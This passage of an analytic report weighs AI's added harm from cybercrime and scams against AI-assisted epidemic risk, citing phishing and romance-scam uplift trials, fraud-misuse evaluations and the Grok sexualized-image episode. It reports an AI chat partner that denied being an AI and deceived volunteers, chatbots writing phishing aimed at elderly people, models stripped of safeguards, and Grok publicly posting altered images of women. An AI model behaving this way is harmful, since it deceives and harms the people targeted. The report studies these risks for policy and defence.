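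The last component is spending on prevention. Three market research firms put global cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint and assume that half of it went to prevention, since the business estimate already includes the cost of responding to attacks. They could not check how the three firms calculated their figures.

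The total of $500 billion a year consists of $200 billion for businesses, $200 billion for individuals and $100 billion for prevention. Lukosiute and colleagues give a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which appears to be a judgement, since they show no calculation for it. Elsewhere in the report they give a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues also compare the result with other evidence. The FBI's 2024 total implies about $630 billion in direct losses worldwide if victims report a tenth of their losses to the bureau, or $70 billion if they report nine-tenths. From estimates of how many people work in scam centers, many of them victims of trafficking, and how much each one brings in, the researchers suspect that these workers earn their bosses between $35 billion and $111 billion a year. That covers only part of the world's fraud. These checks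 are imprecise, but together they make it hard to believe that the cost is only a few billion dollars, or that it is tens of trillions.

### The trillion-dollar figures

Some estimates are much larger. eSentire, a cybersecurity company, put the cost of cybercrime at $9.5 trillion for 2024, close to a tenth of the world's economic output. It didn't publish a method, so nobody outside the company can check the figure. Lukosiute and colleagues note that companies like this have a commercial reason to publish large figures, which bring publicity and make their products look more necessary. This incentive doesn't prove any particular figure wrong.

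Some high figures come from researchers with no commercial interest in them. In 2018, the research institute RAND published three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. The first two estimate how much value attackers could destroy or steal, but not how often they will try or succeed. The second treats every asset as exposed, including cornfields. The third takes the share of revenue lost in about 900 unusually severe recorded incidents and applies it to whole industries. Lukosiute and colleagues regard all three as estimates of the most that could be at risk, and point out that RAND was not trying to measure actual yearly losses.

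### Why AI's effect doesn't show up in the totals

Even the more careful estimate, $500 billion, is too imprecise to reveal a change caused by AI. Its interval is $900 billion wide, so it would be hard to see an extra $100 billion a year, enough to reach the level of harm named in some company frameworks. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that no available source could detect such a rise directly, because most victims don't report, definitions of cybercrime keep changing, and countries measure it differently.

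The FBI's own series is more consistent, but reported losses were already rising fast before chatbots were in wide use. They grew by about 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. AI may still have added to losses after 2022, since they might have leveled off without it.

Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in crime. Phishing complaints fell by more than a third between 2023 and 2025, although language models should make phishing cheaper. Over the same period, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in how people filled in the form, or in how the FBI sorted the complaints, seems more likely to explain both trends than a change in what criminals did.

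Defenders also use AI. If it helps banks block more fraudulent payments, total losses could fall or stay flat even as criminals make many more attempts. Lukosiute and colleagues therefore suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in the number of people fraud operations employ. They propose that a standing panel of experts regularly review this evidence and estimate how much AI has added to each type of crime.

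## Experiments in which AI replaces scammers' labor

Experiments can separate AI's contribution from everything else that changes from year to year, which national loss figures can't do. Researchers can give AI to some people and not to others, set them the same task and compare the results. Several teams have run similar experiments with scams, using volunteers or university staff as the targets. Most measured how often a scam works, but few measured the cost of each attempt, which largely determines how many attempts a gang can afford.

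### How an uplift trial works

Experiments of this kind are uplift trials, for which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend at least three groups in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). In the first, people work without AI but with search engines and their other usual tools. In the second, the model works alone, and in the third, people work with the model. Researchers then divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If people can do the task only with AI, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

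The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the group without the model couldn't use a search engine, the model would get credit for facts anyone can look up. Vaccaro and colleagues criticize existing trials, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, for having too few participants, no proper control group, or methods too different to compare.

Such trials usually measure performance as the share of attempts that succeed or as a score for the quality of the work. These measures suit a task like making a pathogen, where one success would be a disaster, but they work badly for scams. Suppose a gang spends $10,000 a week on labor, and AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $2 to $0.10 without making it more convincing. The gang could then make 100,000 attempts a week instead of 5,000, but the share that succeed would not rise.

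| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly budget | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $2 | $0.10 |
| Attempts per week | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Successes per week | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cost per success | $200 | $10 |

A trial that compared success rates would give a ratio of 1, or no uplift, even though the gang scammed 20 times as many people. The AI's success rate would have to fall to 0.05%, a twentieth of the rate of the humans it replaced, to bring the gang back to 50 victims a week.

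An uplift trial can capture this. Vaccaro and colleagues note that the ratio also works for measures such as items processed per minute. If researchers gave both groups the same budget, instead of the same number of targets, and counted successes, the ratio in this example would be 20.

Some formal risk models have the same gap. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might argue that the risk from its model stays below a set limit. The paper's imaginary developer uses the expected harm formula, N × P × h, in which AI affects only P, the chance of success. Each attacker is willing to spend a certain amount of time, and spending more makes success likelier. A helpful model lets attackers get further in the same time, while safeguards slow them down by making them look for workarounds. The number of attempts per year,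 N, is fixed.

Clymer and colleagues had in mind novices attempting something on a large scale, with each attempt taking more than two weeks. Fixing the number of attempts is a tolerable simplification there, although more people might try if it became easier. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and say that a developer can compensate by choosing conservative values. But a scammer who can write a message in one minute instead of ten will probably use the other nine to write to nine more people rather than to improve the message. If a developer applied this model to the gang in the table, with attempts fixed at 5,000 and the success rate unchanged, it would conclude that AI added no harm.

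### Phishing emails

One experiment came close to reproducing the example. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails tailored to the recipient. They recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and assigned them at random to four groups. In the group that got ordinary spam, 12% of people clicked on the link, compared with 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself, and 56% when people could correct the AI's work. The ratio for the fully automated emails is therefore 1 against the experts and 4.5 against ordinary spam. The relevant ratio depends on what a criminal would have sent without AI.

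In an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), the team reported that researching a target and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes. Checking and correcting the AI's work took less than three minutes. The fully automated version needed no human time and cost about four cents per email.

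The two human baselines aren't comparable. The 34 minutes is an average for four emails that the researchers wrote individually to time the work. In the experiment, the experts sent a single message about research opportunities to everyone in a group of about 25, which took very little work per person. Nobody tested how many people would click on the emails that took 34 minutes. The groups were also so small that the true rates could easily differ in either direction, even though both were measured at 54%.

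A much larger experiment found that AI was clearly worse than a human at phishing. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Their system, which ran on open-weight models, searched the web for each person's email address, summarized what it found and wrote a personalized message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

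| Type of email | Recipients | Clicked | Cost of each email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized by hand | 100 | 24.2% | 7 minutes of skilled work |
| Personalized by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% | Less than $0.03 |
| Generic, written by hand | 2,166 | 4.1% | One text for everyone |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% | One text for everyone |

The AI's personalized emails were about 40% as successful as the researcher's, but they cost far less. If labor costs $17 an hour, the seven minutes spent writing each email by hand cost $2, the same as in the example. For $10,000, a gang could send 5,000 handwritten emails and get about 1,200 clicks, or send about 330,000 AI emails and get about 33,000. The gang would get more than 27 times as many clicks for its money with AI, provided it could find that many people to write to.

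The comparison with generic emails is different because someone writes a generic email once and sends it to everybody, so labor never limited the number sent. Here AI helps by raising the success rate, which an ordinary uplift trial can detect. Czybik and colleagues report that personalizing emails with AI almost tripled the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online and seem to have been less likely to click on anything. Among the roughly 600 employees who had such information and got generic emails, 3.3% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the subgroup. Compared with them, personalization came closer to doubling the click rate.

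The labor-cost example therefore fits scams that used to require a person to give each victim individual attention, but it doesn't describe bulk phishing very well.

In a separate test, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. The paper, presented at a 2026 workshop, describes these people as "compromised", although all they did was click. Nobody received an email written by a human, so the test cannot show whether AI made the phishing more successful. It doesn't measure cost either, though Heiding and Lermen argue that AI transforms the economics of phishing by making unique emails almost free. The test does show that ordinary chatbots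 will write messages that fool some of the people scammers most like to target. Meta's model wrote one of the emails in response to a prompt that openly gave the goal as scamming users for money.

### Romance-baiting conversations

Romance-baiting scams need individual attention for each victim. The scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Much of the work takes place in guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal syndicates force trafficked people to write the messages.

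For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had been inside these operations, most of them trafficking survivors. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The remaining 13% took the money, laundered it and ran the business. Starting in late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some operations were also experimenting with having one worker use AI to talk to several victims at once, which increases the number of attempts per worker.

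The researchers then tested whether AI could do the trust-building by itself. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were both human. One was an AI system that made typing errors, paused before replying and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more.

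This experiment measures success, not cost, and the 46% and 18% figures are shaky. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, not experienced scammers with quotas to meet. The two partners recommended different apps, and the volunteers, unlike real targets, had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings. Still, the labor-cost example only requires the AI to be roughly as good as a human, and the result makes that believable for a week of conversation.

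Insiders said in the interviews that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labor was still cheaper than paying an AI company for access to its models. This counts against the example, since a gang that pays its workers little or nothing isn't spending $2 on each attempt and has less to gain from replacing them. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as AI gets cheaper and police raids make the compounds harder to run. But their interviews suggest that around 2025, automation saved more for gangs that paid normal wages than for those that relied on forced labor.

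### Requests for criminal advice

Researchers can also ask a model for help with a fraud and grade what it writes. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) did this at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of company executives. For each scenario, they sent a model 12 prompts in a row, covering six stages of the crime from planning to scaling up. Some prompts stated the criminal purpose, while others disguised it, for example as security research. Another model graded the 20,088 responses on two scales from 1 to 6.

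One scale measured actionability, or whether a criminal could use the response right away. The model refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of responses, which scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level of ready-to-use material. Among "uncensored" models, which people had retrained to remove their safety guardrails, 22.5% of responses reached that level. Mai and colleagues conclude that the information current text models provide adds relatively little to fraud, unless the criminal makes a serious effort to get around the safeguards.

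The evaluation doesn't measure whether scams succeed or how much work a model saves, because nobody tried to deceive anyone and nobody timed the work with and without a model. Its result is compatible with the interviews, in which every insider asked about AI used ChatGPT daily, because the two are about different kinds of help. A scam compound already has a playbook and trains its workers, so it has little need for a plan from a chatbot. It needs someone to translate and answer friendly messages all day, and a request to do that may contain nothing obviously criminal. Even the prompts about scaling up asked for help reaching more victims, not for a model to write to them. The top two grades, which are for tools that can carry out tasks themselves, come closest to covering the replacement of labor, but very few responses earned them.

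Mai and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limitation. They cite Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluations should include economic measures and consider how attackers adopt new tools.

### What limits the number of victims

Twenty times as many attempts may not produce twenty times as many victims. A gang also needs people to contact, a way past spam filters and banks, and money mules, who receive stolen funds in their own accounts and pass them on. Any of these could limit the number of victims once messages are cheap. If the gang in the example can only collect money from 200 victims a week, AI will raise its successes from 50 to 200, not 1,000. If it can collect from only 50, cheaper labor will only lower its costs.

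The best evidence for a bottleneck comes from the romance-baiting interviews. Insiders consistently said that senior specialists take over when it is time to extract the money, and that syndicates consider this stage and the laundering too important to leave to AI. A syndicate could therefore automate most of its conversations and still have only a few people able to extract the money. It would probably still benefit, because workers already drop targets who seem poor or suspicious, and more conversations would let the specialists concentrate on the richest and most trusting people. The number of victims might stay the same while the loss per victim rose.

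Evidence about banks and mules is much thinner. One of the older volunteers, a retired physician of 85, told Heiding and Lermen that he had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the payment. So bank controls can work, but none of these studies measured what share of scam payments banks stop, or how hard it is to recruit mules. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts over four years. Laundering capacity is evidently large, but we can't tell from this figure whether any of it is unused.

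Spam filters don't seem to be much of an obstacle to individual emails. When Czybik and colleagues ran their 3,949 emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one, but they had set it to let every email through for the experiment. They point out that a large campaign is easier to catch once defenders notice a pattern, such as recurring sender names. AI removes some of these patterns by wording every email differently, but the sender still needs domains and accounts, which cost money.

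Potential victims may also run out or become more careful. Czybik and colleagues found public information for only about half of the employees, so their system could not personalize emails to the rest. The handwritten generic email had a lower click rate (4.1%) than similar emails in the university's 2024 exercises (5.3% and 7.0%). Staff may have learned from the earlier exercises, although the researchers say holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the drop.

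Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but they concede that the estimate ignores the possibility that more phishing will make people more cautious, which would lower profits. They also cite an earlier simulation which suggested that phishing is generally so unprofitable that only people very willing to take risks would try it. If low profits keep most would-be criminals away, a large cut in costs could bring in many new ones, and N would rise even if existing gangs sent no more messages. The simulation's result therefore doesn't necessarily support the view that fraud is hard to scale.

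Because of bottlenecks, successful scams can't be assumed to rise in proportion to attempts. But treating the number of attempts as fixed would make sense only if gangs couldn't collect from more victims than they do now. That seems unlikely while reported losses are still rising, although some of the growth may have come from larger thefts rather than more thefts. Experiments on volunteers can't show how tight the limits are. Researchers would need data on how many scam payments banks refuse, for example, and how much gangs pay money mules. If mules are scarce, their pay should rise as AI makes scam messages cheaper.

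## Cybercrime and an AI-assisted epidemic compared by expected harm

Without data on those limits, nobody can predict how much AI will increase losses from fraud. It is easier to calculate how large an increase would do as much expected harm as a given catastrophe. GovAI has published the two estimates this requires, the yearly cost of cybercrime ($500 billion, based mainly on surveys of victims) and the number of deaths to expect each year if AI helped individuals start epidemics. On GovAI's central figures, the added epidemic risk does about as much expected harm as a 20% rise in cybercrime.

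### The epidemic model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only attacks in which one to five people, acting without orders from a state or terrorist organization, make a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He asks what would happen if AI lowered the barriers of laboratory skill and planning, two of the reasons such an attack is now very unlikely.

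He proposes a concrete test result for each barrier. For laboratory skill, a randomized trial would have to show that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. For planning, expert judges would have to give the plans that graduates write with AI a satisfactory score of 7 out of 9. In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

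The model multiplies six quantities. The first four determine how many people attempt an attack with a working virus, and Righetti estimates them separately for three groups. The arrows in the table show the change if AI gives both kinds of help.

| Group | People with the means | Could make the virus | Would get away with it | Would try in a given year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 (no change) |
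| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26–33% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26–33% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(The published tables label the fourth column as the share who would be caught or stopped. The text treats it as a success rate, though, and the figure of 22,000 capable PhDs fits only that reading.)

The fifth quantity is the chance, about 20%, that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people. The sixth is the death toll if it does. Righetti estimates 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, based on past natural epidemics.

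AI help raises the number of people who could carry out an attack from about 89,000 to 981,000, an elevenfold increase. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.0%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, a value from US government guidance, the extra 12,000 deaths come to $105 billion, which Righetti rounds to $100 billion.

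In this case N is tiny. The figures imply about one attempt with a working virus per century without AI, and about one every 20 years with it. Anterola and colleagues' breakdown of cybercrime includes 80 million phishing attempts in a single year. Yet the number of attempts matters as much for epidemics as it does for fraud. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10%, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only their willingness to try, to one in a million, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. Raising both took expected deaths above 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial can measure the graduates' success rate but not their willingness to try.

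### How firm the epidemic figures are

The 90% interval for expected deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would try and whether any virus they could make would start an epidemic.

To estimate how many people would try, he averaged two methods, one based on past incidents and the other on the number of people with beliefs that might justify mass killing and how often other extremists turn to violence. He estimated that an average person has a one-in-a-billion chance of seriously attempting this in a given year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. He doesn't expect further research to narrow the range much. Public records are a poor guide because they leave out many failed plots. They show about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, while some experts told him that more than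 ten people a year set out to use it.

Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, reviewed the estimates and supplied their own. Their median estimate for the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% a year without AI to 0.6% with it, and their median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. The specialists' median for deaths rose less, from 5,000 to 7,000. These answers aren't fully independent, because the reviewers had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning. Even so, they disagreed so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

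Anterola and colleagues declined to estimate expected deaths from biological attacks. They argue that sophisticated attacks have almost never happened, so a risk model can't be checked against real outcomes, however carefully experts choose its inputs. They also found that AI models released up to April 2026 helped a great deal with information but had a small and uncertain effect on the whole process of making and using a weapon. Those models may therefore still have been some way short of Righetti's thresholds.

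### The rise in cybercrime that would match it

Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion a year to their $500 billion baseline. They chose $100 billion because some companies' frameworks have used that figure, which also happens to be the cost of the 12,000 extra deaths. Their baseline is uncertain by a factor of ten. If cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, a 10% rise would add $100 billion, but if it costs $100 billion, it would have to double.

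They describe 20% as a relatively modest increase that criminals could achieve by using existing methods more efficiently. The experiments on phishing and romance-baiting make that plausible for scams that need individual attention, but nobody has measured a rise of that size. The two sets of assumptions applied earlier to the FBI's figures imply that AI raised reported losses by about 6% or by 0.5%. Losses would rise by 20% if, for example, criminals used AI in the crimes behind half of all losses, and a third of those losses would not have happened without it.

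Cybercrime is less likely to match the expected harm in Righetti's second scenario, in which AI or some other technology also helps to discover new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly more than in the first scenario, to 1.3%, but he raises the average toll to 10 million deaths. That makes about 50,000 more expected deaths a year than without AI, at a cost of about $440 billion. Cybercrime would have to rise by almost 90% to match that cost, and no evidence on fraud so far suggests that AI has an effect of that size.

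Righetti compares expected harm per year with the figures for deaths and losses in OpenAI's framework, and concludes that both scenarios would count as severe harm. A company that accepts this method for epidemics has no obvious reason to reject it for cybercrime. However, an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet OpenAI's definition without any averaging, whereas cybercrime meets it only if someone adds up the losses.

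### The $67.9 billion estimate

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime. They assume that anyone can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, through the developer's service. They divide cybercrime into ten types of attack and assume that AI increases attempts at each type by some percentage. For phishing, they assume 20% more attempts, or 16 million a year. They then multiply the extra attempts of each type by the chance of success and the loss from each successful attack.

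| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email compromise and similar fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
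| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four types of elite attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion, a 13.6% rise in cybercrime. The attacks in the first four rows need the least skill and contribute $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. The elite attacks, which include the disruption of critical infrastructure, contribute less than half a percent.

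At $8.75 million per death, $67.9 billion is equivalent to about 7,800 deaths. That is fewer than the 12,000 extra deaths in Righetti's estimate but more than the 6,000 that his reviewers' medians imply. On these numbers, whether frequent small harms outweigh the rare catastrophe depends on whose estimate of the epidemic one accepts.

The cyber figures are no more reliable. Anterola and colleagues fitted the baseline to the $500 billion total, so they call the dominance of low-skill attacks "a modelling choice rather than an independent finding". They also assume that AI increases attempts at low-skill attacks by 10% to 20% and at elite attacks by only 2% to 5%, so the low-skill types make up 52% of the baseline harm but 73% of the harm that AI adds.

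The mean loss in phishing complaints to the FBI was about $1,100 in 2025, below the assumed $10,000. Using the FBI figure reduces the phishing row to about $2 billion and the total to about $51 billion. The true mean loss is probably between $1,100 and $10,000, since the FBI records many thefts that began with phishing under other crimes. The ten types also have no separate entry for investment fraud, the largest source of losses reported to the FBI.

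In another respect, the total may be too low, because it counts only the extra attempts and leaves out any benefit AI gives to criminals who already carry out these attacks. If AI raised the success rates of their existing attempts to the levels in the first six rows, the total would rise by roughly $97 billion.

The estimate also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues think this omission matters most for low-skill attacks, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature, though they cite no measurement. They recalculated the total for several levels of defense.

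| Share of added low-skill harm that AI defenses prevent | Total added harm a year |
|---|---|
| None | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| All | $18.25 billion |

They emphasize that even the last figure is far above $1 billion. But almost all of the remaining $18.25 billion comes from break-ins at large firms, which the companies' frameworks already test for. If defenders performed that well, the frameworks would miss little added harm.

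### What the proposed trigger measures

Anterola and colleagues also propose a common threshold for all developers. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, at a rate clearly above zero and on a fixed computing budget. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, completed it in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

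In the $67.9 billion calculation, success on this test affects only the two rows for large firms. The total falls to $55.9 billion with two successes out of ten instead of six, and to $49.9 billion with none. A model that never completed the simulated attack would stay below the threshold, but by the same calculation it would add almost three-quarters as much harm as Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this. They justify the threshold by the sudden appearance of a new ability, and they say it would stand even if their dollar figures changed. That is a reasonable argument for testing network intrusion. They also want to track how well models find and exploit software flaws. But a gang that sends phishing emails or impersonates company executives needs neither ability, so the threshold has no connection with the largest part of expected harm, which is their basic measure.

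The $49.9 billion figure itself assumes that a weaker model helps low-skill criminals exactly as much as Mythos Preview does. This is fairly believable for writing emails. The phishing experiment at the German university used open-weight models, and their personalized messages worked well enough to be profitable.

Unlike the intrusion test, access controls do affect low-skill attacks. Anterola and colleagues calculate that added harm would fall to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers could use the model. They assume that vetting would cut the exposure from the least skilled criminals to 0.1% of its level under public access, but only to 9% for state-backed groups, which can pose as legitimate customers. These percentages are guesses, but the general pattern makes sense because a petty fraudster is less able than a government to set up a convincing front company. Vetting would also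 shut out most ordinary users.

### Stolen money and the price of a death

When a fraudster takes $5,000 from someone, the fraudster gains what the victim loses, so part of the cost of cybercrime is only a transfer. Nobody gains anything comparable from an epidemic. Lukosiute and colleagues define direct losses as money that passes from victims to criminals. On their figures, direct losses make up about $275 billion of the $500 billion cost of cybercrime, with $200 billion coming from individuals and about $75 billion from businesses. The remaining $225 billion pays for repairs, investigations and prevention, which use labor and equipment that could have gone to something else. If transfers didn't count as harm at all, cybercrime would have to rise by about 45%, instead of 20%, to match the epidemic risk.

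That adjustment is probably too large. Few people would count a gang's profits as a benefit to society, and the gang also uses resources in earning them. Lukosiute and colleagues use a conservative estimate that criminals force 370,000 people to work in scam centers. Those people suffer, and society loses whatever else they might have produced. The researchers also think the harms they left out, such as victims' distress and lost public trust in online services, may well exceed the costs they counted.

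The value placed on a death makes a larger difference. The $8.75 million figure is American, although most victims of a global epidemic would live in poorer countries. Righetti accepts that lower values are defensible for a worldwide estimate, and he lists $3 million and $1.3 million among the alternatives. At $3 million per death, the 12,000 extra deaths cost $36 billion, which a 7% rise in cybercrime would match. At $1.3 million, a 3% rise would be enough. These lower values favor the view that small harms matter more, but they do so by valuing the lives lost at less, which many people will find a poor reason to accept it.

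California's law suggests a much higher value. Its definition of catastrophic risk equates the death or serious injury of 50 people with $1 billion in damage, or $20 million per person. At that rate, the extra deaths would cost $240 billion, and cybercrime would have to rise by 48% to match that. Any threshold that includes both deaths and dollars implies an exchange rate between them, though legislators may never have thought of it that way.

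Epidemics also damage the economy. Righetti leaves this damage out of his headline figure, but he estimates it at about $570,000 per death, so including it would raise the cost by only 7%.

Some people reject the conversion altogether. They might say that no number of thefts, from people who mostly recover, can outweigh a death. They would compare fraud with an epidemic only by the deaths each causes, which for fraud include suicides among victims who lost their savings. Neither GovAI report estimates how many deaths fraud causes, but the total is probably well below 12,000 a year, so anyone who takes this view has good reason to put the epidemic first.

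### Averages and extreme outcomes

Righetti estimates 14,000 expected deaths, but multiplying his inputs, a 1.05% chance and 2.5 million deaths, gives about 26,000. His figure is probably the median of his simulations, the value that half of them exceed. Expected harm is the mean, which a few simulations with very high death tolls can pull far above the median.

His instructions to reviewers include the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is slightly over a million deaths. The worst case accounts for 96% of that, so someone who looked only at the more likely outcomes would miss nearly all of the expected harm.

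Righetti uses lognormal distributions, which have a long tail of high values, for many of his inputs. If the simulated death tolls are also lognormal, his intervals imply a mean about four times the median. AI help would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000, and cybercrime would have to rise by almost 90% to add as much expected harm. Using the mean would also raise the $500 billion cybercrime baseline, but by less than a third, because its interval is much narrower.

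Estimates of the tail's size depend on evidence about very large epidemics, which are rare. Righetti compared several estimates of the average death toll and found that most were between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 400,000 and 1.1 million. In a separate, larger survey by Williams and colleagues, forecasters, especially the subject-matter experts, thought that an epidemic of human origin was much less likely to kill that many people than the historical record implies.

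The model also leaves out other ways AI could contribute to mass deaths, including attacks by states or larger terrorist groups, chemical weapons, and germs such as anthrax that rarely spread from person to person. Righetti suggests treating his figure as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI systems that pass his thresholds. The risk of losing control over an AI system would be additional. A complete comparison would have to add all of these risks to one side and every frequent harm besides cybercrime to the other.

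The possibility of human extinction can outweigh everything else, even at a very low probability. A one-in-a-million chance each year of an event that kills all 8 billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths a year, without counting anyone who would have been born later. At $8.75 million per death, that is $70 billion a year, slightly more than the $67.9 billion estimate for cybercrime. Righetti gives his reviewers the same one-in-a-million figure for the yearly chance that an asteroid 2 kilometers wide hits the Earth.

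If AI added a one-in-100,000 chance instead, the expected cost would be $700 billion a year, more than the central estimate for all of today's cybercrime. At one in 10 million, it would be $7 billion, equal to a 1.4% rise in cybercrime. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting them and tracking their orbits, but nobody has similar evidence about extinction caused by AI, so a person who believes one of these probabilities can't prove it to someone who believes another. There are also arguments for giving catastrophes more weight than their expected value.

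### What the answer depends on

Whether cybercrime or an AI-assisted epidemic has the higher expected harm depends mainly on how much AI adds to cybercrime and which estimate is used for the epidemic. The table shows how much cybercrime would have to rise to match each estimate, assuming a value of $8.75 million per death and a baseline of $500 billion in cybercrime losses.

| Estimate of the catastrophe | Added expected deaths a year | Matching rise in cybercrime |
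|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, medians of the six specialists | 2,000 | 3.5% |
| Epidemic, medians of all eleven reviewers | 6,000 | 10.5% |
| Extinction, at one in a million a year | 8,000 | 14% |
| Epidemic, GovAI's median | 12,000 | 21% |
| Epidemic, GovAI's approximate mean | About 50,000 | Almost 90% |
| Epidemic with virus discovery, GovAI's median | 50,000 | Almost 90% |

The 13.6% rise that Anterola and colleagues assume exceeds the first two estimates, nearly equals the third and falls well short of the others. The first two rows should also use means instead of medians, which would raise those estimates. High volume can therefore make up for low severity, but on present evidence the case that it does so for cybercrime is weaker than it first appears from the 20% figure.

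These figures describe harm before developers add safeguards, which could reverse the order. Righetti recommends targeted measures, such as filters that block dangerous biological requests and the removal of hazardous material from training data. These measures do not reduce fraud. Anterola and colleagues assume that ordinary safety filters would reduce the added harm from cybercrime from $67.9 billion to $39.3 billion. If biological safeguards prevented more than about 63% of the added epidemic risk, the added harm from an epidemic would fall from $105 billion to less than the $39.3 billion from cybercrime. Users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so both harms could stay near their original size or exceed it.

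## Sexualized images made with Grok and the counting of non-monetary harm

Analysts can compare fraud with epidemics because stolen money already has a dollar value and governments have standard values for a death. These values don't measure the harm of a fake sexual image of a real person, which usually costs the victim no money and kills nobody. At the end of 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing hundreds of thousands of sexualized images a day. Several groups estimated the number of images, but the harm they did is harder to estimate.

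### The flood of images on X

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that Musk also owns. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request like "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly, where she and her followers could see it. People were already using Grok this way in May 2025. According to a later lawsuit by Virginia, xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply.

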